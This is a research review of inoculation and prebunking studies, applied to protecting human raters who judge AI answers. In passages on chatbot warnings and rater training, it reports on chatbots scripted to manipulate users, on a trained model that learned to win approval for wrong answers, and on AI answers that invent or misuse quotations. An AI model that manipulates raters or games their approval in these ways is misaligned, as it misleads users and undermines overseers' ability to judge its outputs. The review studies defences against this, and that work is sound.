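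The experiment had 150 American participants, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages were meant to be manipulative, and each of these led to a decision. In one, the chatbot warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative.

One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups received warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, and the other had to type a reply before continuing. The table shows how often people followed the manipulative recommendations and how often they used a button to flag manipulative messages.

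| Group | Recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant drop compared with no help, but this doesn't establish that they worked better than the other methods. Their advantage over warnings that required a reply was not significant (p = 0.194 after correction for multiple comparisons), and both briefings came fairly close to a significant effect (p = 0.073). With 30 people per group, the experiment could miss moderate differences.

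The researchers had expected that requiring a reply would help by making people think. The number of interruptions may be one reason it did not help. The published error rates imply about 13 warnings per person over the 28 messages, and roughly 30% of them came at messages that the researchers had not meant to be manipulative. Replying to each warning may have been tiring, though the researchers did not measure effort or attention.

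People who could dismiss the warnings followed fewer recommendations, but they flagged barely more messages than people without help and reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that noticing manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. But people may have seen little point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning. They could also have taken the warning as a signal to refuse the recommendation without judging it themselves.

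Refusing a recommendation was not always the better decision, because a chatbot can flatter someone and then suggest a good museum. The hotel choice is more informative because people could check the price and ratings. Half of the people without help (about 15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (about 4) of those with dismissible warnings. The overall results cover only decisions that followed manipulative messages, so they don't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from following good recommendations.

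These warnings appear on only some answers, so they could help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones if wrong answers triggered them more often. But the tool looks for manipulation, not mistakes, so a calm, neutrally worded proof with a false step would contain nothing for it to flag.

### From a single conversation to a rater's work

Some of the persuasion that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may be due to people who paid little attention to the warning, since only 79.1% of those who saw it correctly remembered it afterward. Assuming that the warning affected only people who took it in, the researchers estimated that it reduced persuasion among them by 8.57 points. That would still leave about a third of the 13.1 points of persuasion in the label group.

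Part of the reduction might be underreporting, because someone who has just read that a chatbot was told to change their mind may not like to admit that it succeeded. The donation choice in Orchinik and Rand's first study is less prone to this problem, but their main result combines it with the attitude questions.

Participants in these experiments also saw the warning for only one conversation or short session, but raters may judge hundreds of answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people could get used to a disclosure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people responded less and less to repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

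The public can trust a disclosure of a chatbot's instructions only as far as it can trust the chatbot's operator. A campaign has a reason to hide the instructions, since people who read the intent warning found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audits.

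A developer has less reason to deceive its own raters, but it may have no persuasion instructions to disclose. In Wen and colleagues' study, training made the model better at winning approval for wrong answers, though nobody had told it to persuade. A warning that it had such instructions would be false, and quoting its real instructions would not reveal this tendency. Orchinik and Rand's general warning would fit better because it includes the point that AI can sound confident and still be wrong, but they tested it only on models instructed to persuade and only on political questions.

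## How inoculation and prebunking work, and how long they last

Inoculation warns people and also gives them a weakened, refuted example of what they should resist. Psychologists developed it in the early 1960s to protect beliefs from persuasion, and later researchers applied it to misinformation under the name prebunking.

### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire started from the idea that people avoid arguments against their beliefs. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing their teeth is very sure that brushing is good, but has had no practice defending that belief. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has never had to build up immunity.

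McGuire therefore worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them. People hold these beliefs strongly but give them up easily under attack, so a defense has plenty of room to show an effect.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in a typical inoculation. The first is threat, the realization that one's belief is open to attack. A forewarning or an unexpected counterargument can produce it. The second is refutational preemption, in which people see some counterarguments and learn why those arguments are wrong. Threat motivates people to prepare a defense, which they can build from the refutations.

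An alternative is a supportive defense, which only gives people reasons for what they already believe. McGuire expected this to do little by itself, because people who think a belief is obvious see no need to study the arguments for it.

### An experiment with health beliefs

McGuire tested these ideas on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. The students rated four beliefs on a 15-point scale: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, see a doctor once a year and brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin has greatly benefited mankind.

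To hide the study's purpose, McGuire told the students they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They had five minutes to read each 600-word message, approximately, and underline the most important clause in each paragraph. A refutational message about yearly checkups might raise the objection that checkups would swamp medical facilities, then answer it. A supportive message might explain that checkups catch illnesses early. The attack then developed two counterarguments in detail. For some students these were the arguments they had just seen refuted, and for others they were new. Everything took place in a single two-hour session.

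Average belief was 12.44 when students read neither a defense nor an attack, and 9.94 when they read only the attack. The table gives average belief after the attack for students who had read a defense first.

| Defense | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

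Refutation alone prevented almost 90% of the drop when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, and practically none of it when the arguments were new. Combining refutation with the supportive message prevented about half of the drop from new arguments, considerably more than the two defenses achieved separately. McGuire had predicted this. He thought refutation works against familiar arguments because it has already answered them, but works against new ones mainly by making people look for reasons to keep their belief, which the supportive message supplies. Some averages are based on as few as 24 ratings, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

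The supportive message raised belief the most when no attack followed, to 13.48, but it gave little protection against an attack. People's confidence after training is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist. McGuire also found that a defense worked about as well after the attack as before it. In this experiment, then, inoculation's only advantage over a correction was that it can be given before anybody has been misled.

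None of this depended on the beliefs being correct. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone. McGuire told the students afterward that he had written the messages as propaganda, without necessarily respecting the evidence. The experiment measured how well people held on to a belief, so a rater inoculated in the same way might hold on to a wrong one.

### What later experiments found

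McGuire's first inoculation experiment, with Demetrios Papageorgis, was also published in 1961. Fransen and colleagues repeated it with students at three Dutch universities, using two truisms, about antibiotics and investing in education. Students read an essay that raised and refuted counterarguments (the inoculation), an essay that only supported the belief, or nothing. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on the belief. In the final sample of 679 students, inoculation protected beliefs better than supportive arguments or no treatment.

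The team measured beliefs after the first essay and again after the attack, so it could separate resistance from any direct effect of the essay. It also excluded students who scored below 10 out of 15 on either belief at the first measurement. The result therefore applies to people who already agree with the belief, and provides little evidence about raters who have no opinion yet.

A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) found that inoculated people were more resistant to persuasion than untreated people by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Their advantage over people given supportive arguments was smaller. Wood and Quinn found a slightly smaller effect, 0.38, for warnings alone, but the two figures come from different sets of experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure what refutation adds to a warning.

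According to Fransen and colleagues, some of the pooled studies found no effect or a negative one, and only about half compared inoculation with supportive arguments. The pool included none of McGuire's experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

Komissarov (2026) notes in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that Banas and Rains's meta-analysis also found resistance to arguments the treatment had not mentioned, which researchers call umbrella protection. This result is more encouraging than the 9.96 in McGuire's table, and timing may partly explain the difference. If refutation works against new arguments by prompting people to think of their own reasons, students who read the attack minutes later had little chance to do so. Komissarov also reports from the same meta-analysis that protection weakened after about 13 days.

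### Four ways to inoculate a rater

Inoculation can refute a specific argument or teach people to recognize a misleading technique. People can read the refutation (passive inoculation) or produce it themselves (active inoculation).

Suppose a rater is given a history passage and an AI's answer about why a canal company closed. According to the passage, a flood destroyed the canal. The AI attributes the closure to a new railway and quotes the company's chairman as saying, "The railway has left us nothing to carry." The chairman says nothing like this in the passage. Before seeing this answer, the rater could have received any of four kinds of training.

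| | Rater reads the refutation | Rater produces the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific argument | A note says that some answers blame the railway and quote the chairman, then points out that the passage contains no such quotation and blames the flood. | The rater receives a brief version of the railway argument, searches the passage and writes a rebuttal. |
| Technique | A lesson shows an invented quotation in an answer about another passage, and explains that searching for its words reveals the problem. | The rater writes a misleading answer about another passage, invents a quotation to support it, and explains how a reader could catch it. |

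McGuire's treatments refuted specific arguments. To write such a refutation for a rater, the developer must already know that the railway answer is wrong, as with any rebuttal. A lesson about technique doesn't require this knowledge, so a developer can write it once and use it for thousands of unfamiliar answers.

The lesson on invented quotations also fits McGuire's theory fairly well. Most readers assume that words in quotation marks come from the source, and they rarely have to defend or question that assumption. But McGuire wanted to protect people's truisms, and this lesson has to make them give one up. It also teaches raters to search the passage for the quotation, which takes a few seconds and separates real quotations from invented ones, so it can help with correct answers as well as wrong ones. The search wouldn't catch a real quotation taken out of context, which the trained model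 in Wen and colleagues' study also used.

McGuire and Papageorgis had people either write a refutation or read one, and Fransen and colleagues report that the results were the same, even though writing takes effort and gives people practice. More recent programs often use games. In *Bad News*, players create and spread a weakened, humorous form of misinformation on a simulated social media site, which is meant to help them recognize the techniques elsewhere.

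### How quickly the protection fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 participants over time in five experiments, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Faunalytics summarizes the methods and results in detail for animal advocates in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

The researchers tested three kinds of inoculation on Americans. The first was a text explaining the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change. The other two, *Bad News* and a video, taught techniques. The video warned people about misinformation and showed them how to spot emotionally manipulative language. The researchers tested people immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days.

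The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. In the final video experiment, inoculated participants still spotted manipulation better than the control group after 30 days, even without a reminder. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as the nearly two-minute one. Maertens and colleagues conclude that text can also remain effective for a month, but Faunalytics describes the text's effect at 30 days as weaker and inconclusive.

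These results don't prove that the effects of videos last longer than those of games. Many participants dropped out of the game experiment, leaving fewer than planned, so it could easily have missed a moderate lasting effect. The game and the video also covered different techniques. But these results, together with those from McGuire and Papageorgis, give little reason to think that the effects of active training last longer.

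All three effects decayed exponentially, losing roughly the same fraction in each equal period. If half of an effect remained after 10 days, a quarter would remain after 20. Most of the loss therefore comes early, so a developer who tested raters only at the end of a training session would overestimate how protected the raters would be a week later.

### Why memory mattered more than threat

Protection could fade because people forget what they learned or stop feeling the need to be on guard. Maertens and colleagues tested how much people remembered of the training and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. People who remembered more resisted better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did in all three kinds of inoculation.

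This alone doesn't show that memory protects people, since those who pay close attention may remember more and also do better on a test of manipulation. The team's experiments with booster sessions examine this better. About 10 days after the final video experiment began, some participants watched the original video again, while others watched a new video that repeated either the lesson on spotting manipulation or the warning about the threat.

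After 30 days, people who had received the lesson again showed 100% of the original effect, compared with about 86% for those who had received the warning again or rewatched the original video. The boosters did not reliably increase motivation, even when they improved memory.

The lesson had the best result, but the difference is hard to interpret. The original video contained both the lesson and the warning, so if only remembering the lesson mattered, rewatching that video should have worked about as well as watching the new memory video. People may have paid less attention to a video they had already seen, or the gap between 86% and 100% may be partly chance. Small differences are less certain because up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one of the five experiments by day 30.

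Boosters showed no statistically significant benefit for the other two kinds of training, whether people reread the climate text or played a shortened version of the game. The evidence for memory boosters therefore comes mainly from the video experiments.

The finding suggests that, after 10 days, reminding raters how to check a quotation would be more useful than warning them again that AI can mislead them. Raters might also forget more slowly than these participants, since their work gives them a daily reason to use what they learned. But nobody in these experiments rated AI answers, and daily use may not help if raters never find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

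### Training delivered by a chatbot

A chatbot, unlike a written lesson, can respond to what a particular person finds convincing. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a system called MindFort to test whether this helps. Its GPT-4o chatbot first appeared to disagree with an accurate belief, then guided the user toward disproving common misconceptions about it.

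Szabó and colleagues recruited 65 people and analyzed results from 61. Each person completed four lessons, on exercise, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. One lesson used the chatbot, and another asked people to research and refute four misconceptions in writing. A third gave them an essay that supported the accurate belief without mentioning any misconceptions, as in McGuire's supportive defense. The fourth included no training. The order of the methods varied between people.

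Immediately after each lesson, people read a persuasive text that attacked the accurate belief and misused citations. They rated their certainty on a 15-point scale before the training, after it and after the attack. The table shows the average changes.

| Training | During training | After the attack | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Supportive essay | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
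| Written refutation | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The middle column shows that people lost significantly less certainty after the attack when they had trained with the chatbot than when they had no training (p = 0.001). The chatbot's advantage over the essay and the written refutation was not significant at first (p = 0.07 and 0.08), but became significant after the researchers adjusted for how much certainty each person had lost without training.

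That adjustment should not have changed the gap between the chatbot and the essay, because each person used every method and the same baseline is subtracted from both of their scores. The columns are also inconsistent. A gain of 0.24 followed by a loss of 0.50 should leave people who used the chatbot 0.26 points below where they started, but the reported figure is 1.35. For the essay, the loss should be 1.51, but the reported figure is 0.54, the smallest of the four.

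A likely explanation is that the researchers removed outliers separately for each measure, so the columns describe slightly different groups of people. If so, the ranking of the methods depends heavily on who was excluded. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and topics, and in that model none of the three methods differed significantly from no training. The chatbot's estimated benefit was 0.32 points, compared with 0.45 for the essay. MindFort shows that a chatbot can deliver this kind of training, but it doesn't show that a chatbot works better than reading. The attack came right after the lesson, so the experiment can't show how long any protection would last.

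### AI-written training before an election

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 5,432 registered US voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote articles that refuted rumors about either noncitizens voting or errors in voter rolls. About 11% of participants read an article, and the rest discussed the same material with a chatbot. The control group received AI-written material on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote.

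Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims about their assigned topic, and rated their agreement with each rumor from 0 to 10. After the election, at least a week later, 4,385 of the participants answered again. In the table, a negative number means people who received the training believed the rumors less than the control group did.

| Rumors | Right after reading | After the election |
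|---|---|---|
| On the topic covered in training | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| On the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small, at most half a point on an 11-point scale. After people read the false articles, belief in the assigned rumors rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 among trained people.

Linegar and colleagues interpret the drop in belief in the other rumors as broader resistance, similar to umbrella protection. However, people read no false articles on that other topic during the experiment, so the result shows less belief in a claim, not resistance to a new attack. The chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security, some of which may have applied to both topics. The training could also have made people doubt claims of election problems in general, and the experiment can't rule that out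 because people rated only false rumors. Trust in the national election did rise slightly at first, by 0.16 points, but the difference was no longer significant after the election.

Articles and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumors by similar amounts, though with only 624 people assigned to articles, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Neither this study nor MindFort gives a developer a strong reason to build a training chatbot when a page of text is cheaper. More usefully, an AI can help write the training. In earlier work, the same team had experts review the AI's drafts and improve its instructions, and found no evidence that the resulting articles were less effective than human-written ones.

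### Learning from an AI's failures

Komissarov proposes inoculating people by letting them experience an AI's failures firsthand. The proposal is partly a response to a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If people enjoy being misled in this way, they are unlikely to notice it without help.

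In Komissarov's account, learners start out enthusiastic and accept what the AI tells them. They then discover that it has invented a citation or praised faulty work, and the embarrassment acts as the threat in McGuire's theory. Finally, they learn to decide case by case whether to accept an output, check it or ask an expert. Komissarov likens a supportive defense to merely telling students that AI invents things, and so expects such warnings to work less well than experience.

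The comparison with McGuire is loose. A supportive defense gives people reasons for a belief they already hold, while telling them that AI invents things is closer to a forewarning. Students also only had to read McGuire's most effective treatment against familiar arguments, so his results don't show that people have to be fooled before they can learn. Inoculation pairs a weakened attack with its refutation, but a student who gets fooled has received the full attack and may learn little unless someone explains how it worked. Komissarov recognizes another difference, that classical inoculation protects an existing attitude, whereas this training is meant to build a new skill.

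The evidence so far comes from an online programming course with 57 students and consists mainly of two anecdotes. One student let an AI design an entire program, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterward designed the overall structure alone, using the AI only for individual functions. Another student asked an AI about a statistical method and received praise, but a classmate immediately found a basic error in it. From then on, the student asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

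Both changes sound sensible, but the course had no control group and no validated test of whether students trusted AI when they should. Komissarov also knew the theory while observing the students and says this may have made supporting examples easier to notice. The paper presents the idea as untested and calls for a randomized trial that compares guided experience of AI failures with ordinary instruction and with no training. The trial would track people's actual decisions about AI over time and test whether experience with one kind of failure, such as flattery, helps them catch another, such as an invented quotation.

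## Whether inoculation improves discernment

Most experiments in the previous section measured whether people kept a belief or rejected false claims. Inoculated people could do well on either measure by doubting everything. Researchers who have examined ratings of both true and false content disagree about what inoculation does, and the disagreement began with games such as *Bad News*.

### The reanalysis of prebunking games

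*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzes the raw data from five papers about two games. *Bad News* takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques, such as impersonating people and discrediting opponents. *Go Viral!* takes about 5 minutes and teaches three techniques used in COVID-19 misinformation. In each study, people rated true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The original researchers had compared average ratings, and one team had left the true items out of its paper.

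Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures discernment separately from distrust. They also calculated response bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher value means a stronger tendency to call items false.

| Game and study | People | AUC, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
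| *Bad News*, 2020, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, first set of items | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, second set of items | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
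| *Go Viral!*, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |

People became significantly more inclined to call items false in seven of the eight tests. AUC rose significantly in only three: the 2019 study and the two studies of *Go Viral!*. In the second *Go Viral!* study, the control group's AUC also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, so the game can account for only part of the improvement.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that the choice of news items may explain the 2019 result. The two true items were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. People had seen both in the news for years and gave them an average of 6.10 out of 7 before playing. The false items were obscure, such as a delay to the next season of *Game of Thrones* over a salary dispute. A game that made people doubt everything would lower the ratings of the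 obscure items but not the famous ones, which would look like better discernment.

The true items in the 2020 comparison with Tetris, such as a fall in the Super Bowl's television ratings, were about as obscure as the false ones. After playing *Bad News*, people rated both kinds as less reliable. Four teams later repeated this experiment with more true tweets, and the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones.

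The evidence of added distrust is therefore strong, but the table doesn't show that discernment stayed the same. AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in seven of the eight tests and by 0.02 on average, while the average change in the five control groups was close to zero. A gain of 0.02 means that a person ranks two more of every hundred pairs of true and false items correctly. In several of these studies each person rated only two or three true items, so a gain that small would be easy to miss.

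### The larger analysis that disagreed

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical or more credulous overall. Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

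The two teams analyzed different data. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham covered two games, whereas Simchon and colleagues also included videos and had many more experiments.

Their methods differed too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a score for each person and tested each experiment separately. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together, using data from each to help estimate the others. This makes a small but consistent gain much easier to detect. But signal detection models usually assume a particular shape for the two bell curves, an assumption that isn't needed when AUC is calculated directly from people's ratings.

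The difference in statistical power could explain why one team found better discernment and the other mostly did not. It doesn't explain the disagreement about distrust, because the shift toward calling items false was large enough to detect in experiments with fewer than 100 people. Perhaps the videos cause less distrust than the games, but Simchon and colleagues report no added bias from either.

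The two teams may also have tested slightly different skills. News can count as "unreliable" because it uses a manipulation technique, even if it is true. In the video experiments in the previous section, for example, researchers tested whether people could spot manipulation. Someone who has just learned to recognize emotional language should do better on such a test, but may be no better at deciding whether an emotional report is true.

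One of Simchon's co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped design *Bad News*. His involvement makes the four replications by other teams more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the meta-analysis. Games like *Bad News* may still increase players' distrust.

Feedback may make the games more useful. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that people discern misinformation better when they also do exercises with feedback. This may be because players learn from a game what to suspect but not when their suspicion was wrong.

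### Inoculation beyond games and videos

An earlier meta-analysis also included written texts, infographics and courses. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and each row draws on a different subset of the studies.

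| Outcome | Studies | Effect of inoculation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of misinformation | 31 | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.23 |
| Credibility of real information | 26 | +0.20 | +0.06 to +0.33 |
| Discernment | 12 | +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.28 |

On average, then, inoculated people believed false information less and true information more, whereas general distrust would have lowered belief in both. But Lu and colleagues estimate that the true effect on the credibility of real information varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.33 around an average of 0.20. If the effects follow a bell curve, inoculation made real information less credible in about a quarter of studies. The discernment results were more consistent, but they came from 12 studies in only five articles.

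Inoculation may also increase belief in real information because readers recognize facts in the test that they saw in the inoculation text. A text that refutes a myth about climate change, for example, often states the facts as well. Lu and colleagues found that belief increased more in studies of climate change, and that inoculation against specific claims raised credibility more than lessons about techniques did. A lesson about techniques would not help a rater in this way, because it contains no facts about the answers the rater will see.

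For health information alone, inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation, but its effect on discernment was only 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.18). That estimate comes from just two studies, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Reminding people to think about accuracy

Inoculation may work better with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether content is true. The 12-country climate experiment by Spampatti and colleagues offers some evidence. Its six protective texts failed on almost every outcome, but one improved people's ability to sort true statements from false ones. That text prompted readers to consider how accurately a piece of information described the state of climate science. The other five covered topics such as the scientific consensus, trust in scientists and the moral case for climate action.

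Only one of the six texts helped people judge the statements. The question about accuracy can explain why, but the warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics can't, because all six texts began with it.

The improvement was small. People who read the accuracy text correctly sorted about a third of a statement more, on average, out of 20. Disinformation had lowered the unprotected group's score by roughly the same amount. Readers' ability to tell true statements from false ones, as measured by signal detection, rose by 0.17 standard deviations. None of the six texts made people noticeably more inclined to call statements false.

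People got better at recognizing false statements that opposed climate action, but not at judging false statements that exaggerated the dangers of climate change or true statements of either kind. Some of the "false" statements were opinions or forecasts, such as the claim that governments should not subsidize renewable energy, so a test with more clear-cut answers would have been better evidence.

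Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that teaching people to spot emotionally manipulative language improved their discernment only when they also received an accuracy prompt, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

A likely reason is that recognizing manipulation is different from judging truth. A true report of a plane crash may be full of frightening detail, and a dry table may contain a false statistic. People who learn only to recognize manipulation may do that instead of judging whether the content is true, and an accuracy prompt reminds them to consider its truth.

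### A lesson based on fact-checked claims

The games teach techniques that researchers selected. Guo and colleagues instead tried to measure which techniques are most common in misinformation. They collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted these into 48 strategies and then 13 groups.

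Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories appeared in only 5.5%, but they occurred with invented information and appeals to fear more often than chance would predict. This combination was common to all 15 languages with enough claims to analyze. Guo and colleagues call their map of techniques and combinations a "playbook".

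They tested it in July 2026 on 749 American adults, whom they assigned at random to one of five conditions:

- No briefing.
- A reminder that a persuasion technique shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true.
- An accuracy prompt asking people to consider whether each claim was accurate, to the best of their knowledge.
- A lesson on the 13 groups of techniques, with three practice claims and feedback.
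- The full briefing, which combined the lesson with the reminder.

Each person then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims. GPT-4o wrote all the false ones. The claims covered eight recent subjects, including the Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. Guo and colleagues preregistered the discernment gap as their main measure.

| Condition | True claims | False claims | Discernment gap | AUC |
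|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Lesson only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Full briefing | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.58). It also raised AUC from 76% to 80%, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers removed three entries that had come through a leaked survey link with made-up identification numbers. They had good reason to remove those entries, but a result that depends on three people out of 752 is fragile, and Guo and colleagues also say that it is not robust.

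Ratings of true claims were nearly identical in all five groups, and the data rule out a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation under the full briefing. Ratings of false claims fell by 0.23 points, although Guo and colleagues had not planned that comparison. So if the full briefing helps people, it does so without the general distrust that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found after the games.

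### The gain on unfamiliar claims

People also rated how familiar they had been with each claim's topic. On unfamiliar claims, the full briefing widened the discernment gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval +0.03 to +0.80). On familiar claims, the estimate was 0.04 (−0.43 to +0.50). In a planned test across all five conditions, the effects of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004), but this test does not isolate the full briefing. The two estimates for the full briefing are imprecise, and their intervals overlap considerably.

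This pattern makes sense because people who don't know the facts can't judge a claim directly and have to rely on how it is written. An accuracy prompt asks people to use what they know, so it should help little when they know nothing. In this experiment it widened the gap on unfamiliar claims by only 0.07 points. Spampatti and colleagues' accuracy question may have worked better because most people know something about climate change.

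Other explanations are possible. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have changed which claims they called unfamiliar. Sessions with the full briefing also typically took 33 minutes, compared with 26 for people who had no briefing. And 15% of people in the two groups that received the lesson dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more patient. Guo and colleagues calculate that the dropouts alone could not reverse the direction of the average effect, but they can't separate the effect of the lesson's content from that of the extra time.

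Few people mentioned the techniques when they explained their ratings. After the full briefing, 4.1% of explanations for false claims named one, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. People can notice a technique without naming it, but the low figure leaves some doubt about how often they applied the lesson.

The test also favored people who had taken the lesson, because the false claims were likely to contain more of the techniques it taught. The researchers produced four fifths of the original pool of false claims by giving GPT-4o a list of persuasion strategies, and in most of those cases they also told it which strategies were common. The true claims came from news and official sources and were mostly plain statements, for instance that the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum was "Rebuilding Trust". The lesson might help less when true claims are just as persuasive, or when the writer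 of a false claim avoids the techniques.

### Larger gains in language models, and one loss

Guo and colleagues gave the same five conditions to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and had it rate 240 false and 40 true claims while imitating 50 American adults. The full briefing widened its discernment gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points, more than five times the 0.23-point gain in people. After the briefing, the model rated false claims as less believable and true ones as more believable.

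But GPT-4o-mini started from a much lower level. After the full briefing, its gap was about the same as that of people who had received no briefing (2.05), and its AUC of 0.81 was close to the 0.80 that people reached with the full briefing. The larger gain mainly shows that the unbriefed model was bad at this task. The 50 imitated adults were also all versions of a single model, so the small statistical uncertainty doesn't mean that other models would respond the same way.

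A second small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did respond differently. The next table compares the same 40 true claims with only the false claims that each model classified as ones it had no factual basis for judging.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini: gap | GPT-4o-mini: AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Reminder only | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
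| Accuracy prompt | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Lesson only | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it received the lesson alone. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims stayed at 4.38. It apparently treated persuasive features in true claims as evidence against them. The model got its best result when the researchers added the reminder that rhetoric doesn't prove falsehood to the lesson.

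Guo and colleagues worried that the lesson alone would also make people doubt true claims, but they found no sign of this in the human experiment. The lesson alone didn't harm GPT-4o-mini's performance either. The reminder seems to be an easy precaution that matters a great deal for some evaluators and little for others.

The models also received a longer reminder than people did. It included an instruction to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and a question about whether the claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge, which is almost word for word an accuracy prompt. The Gemini result therefore resembles the finding by Pennycook and colleagues that a lesson about manipulation needs an accuracy prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the reminder made the difference. The shorter version lacked the accuracy question, which may be one reason it helped people less.

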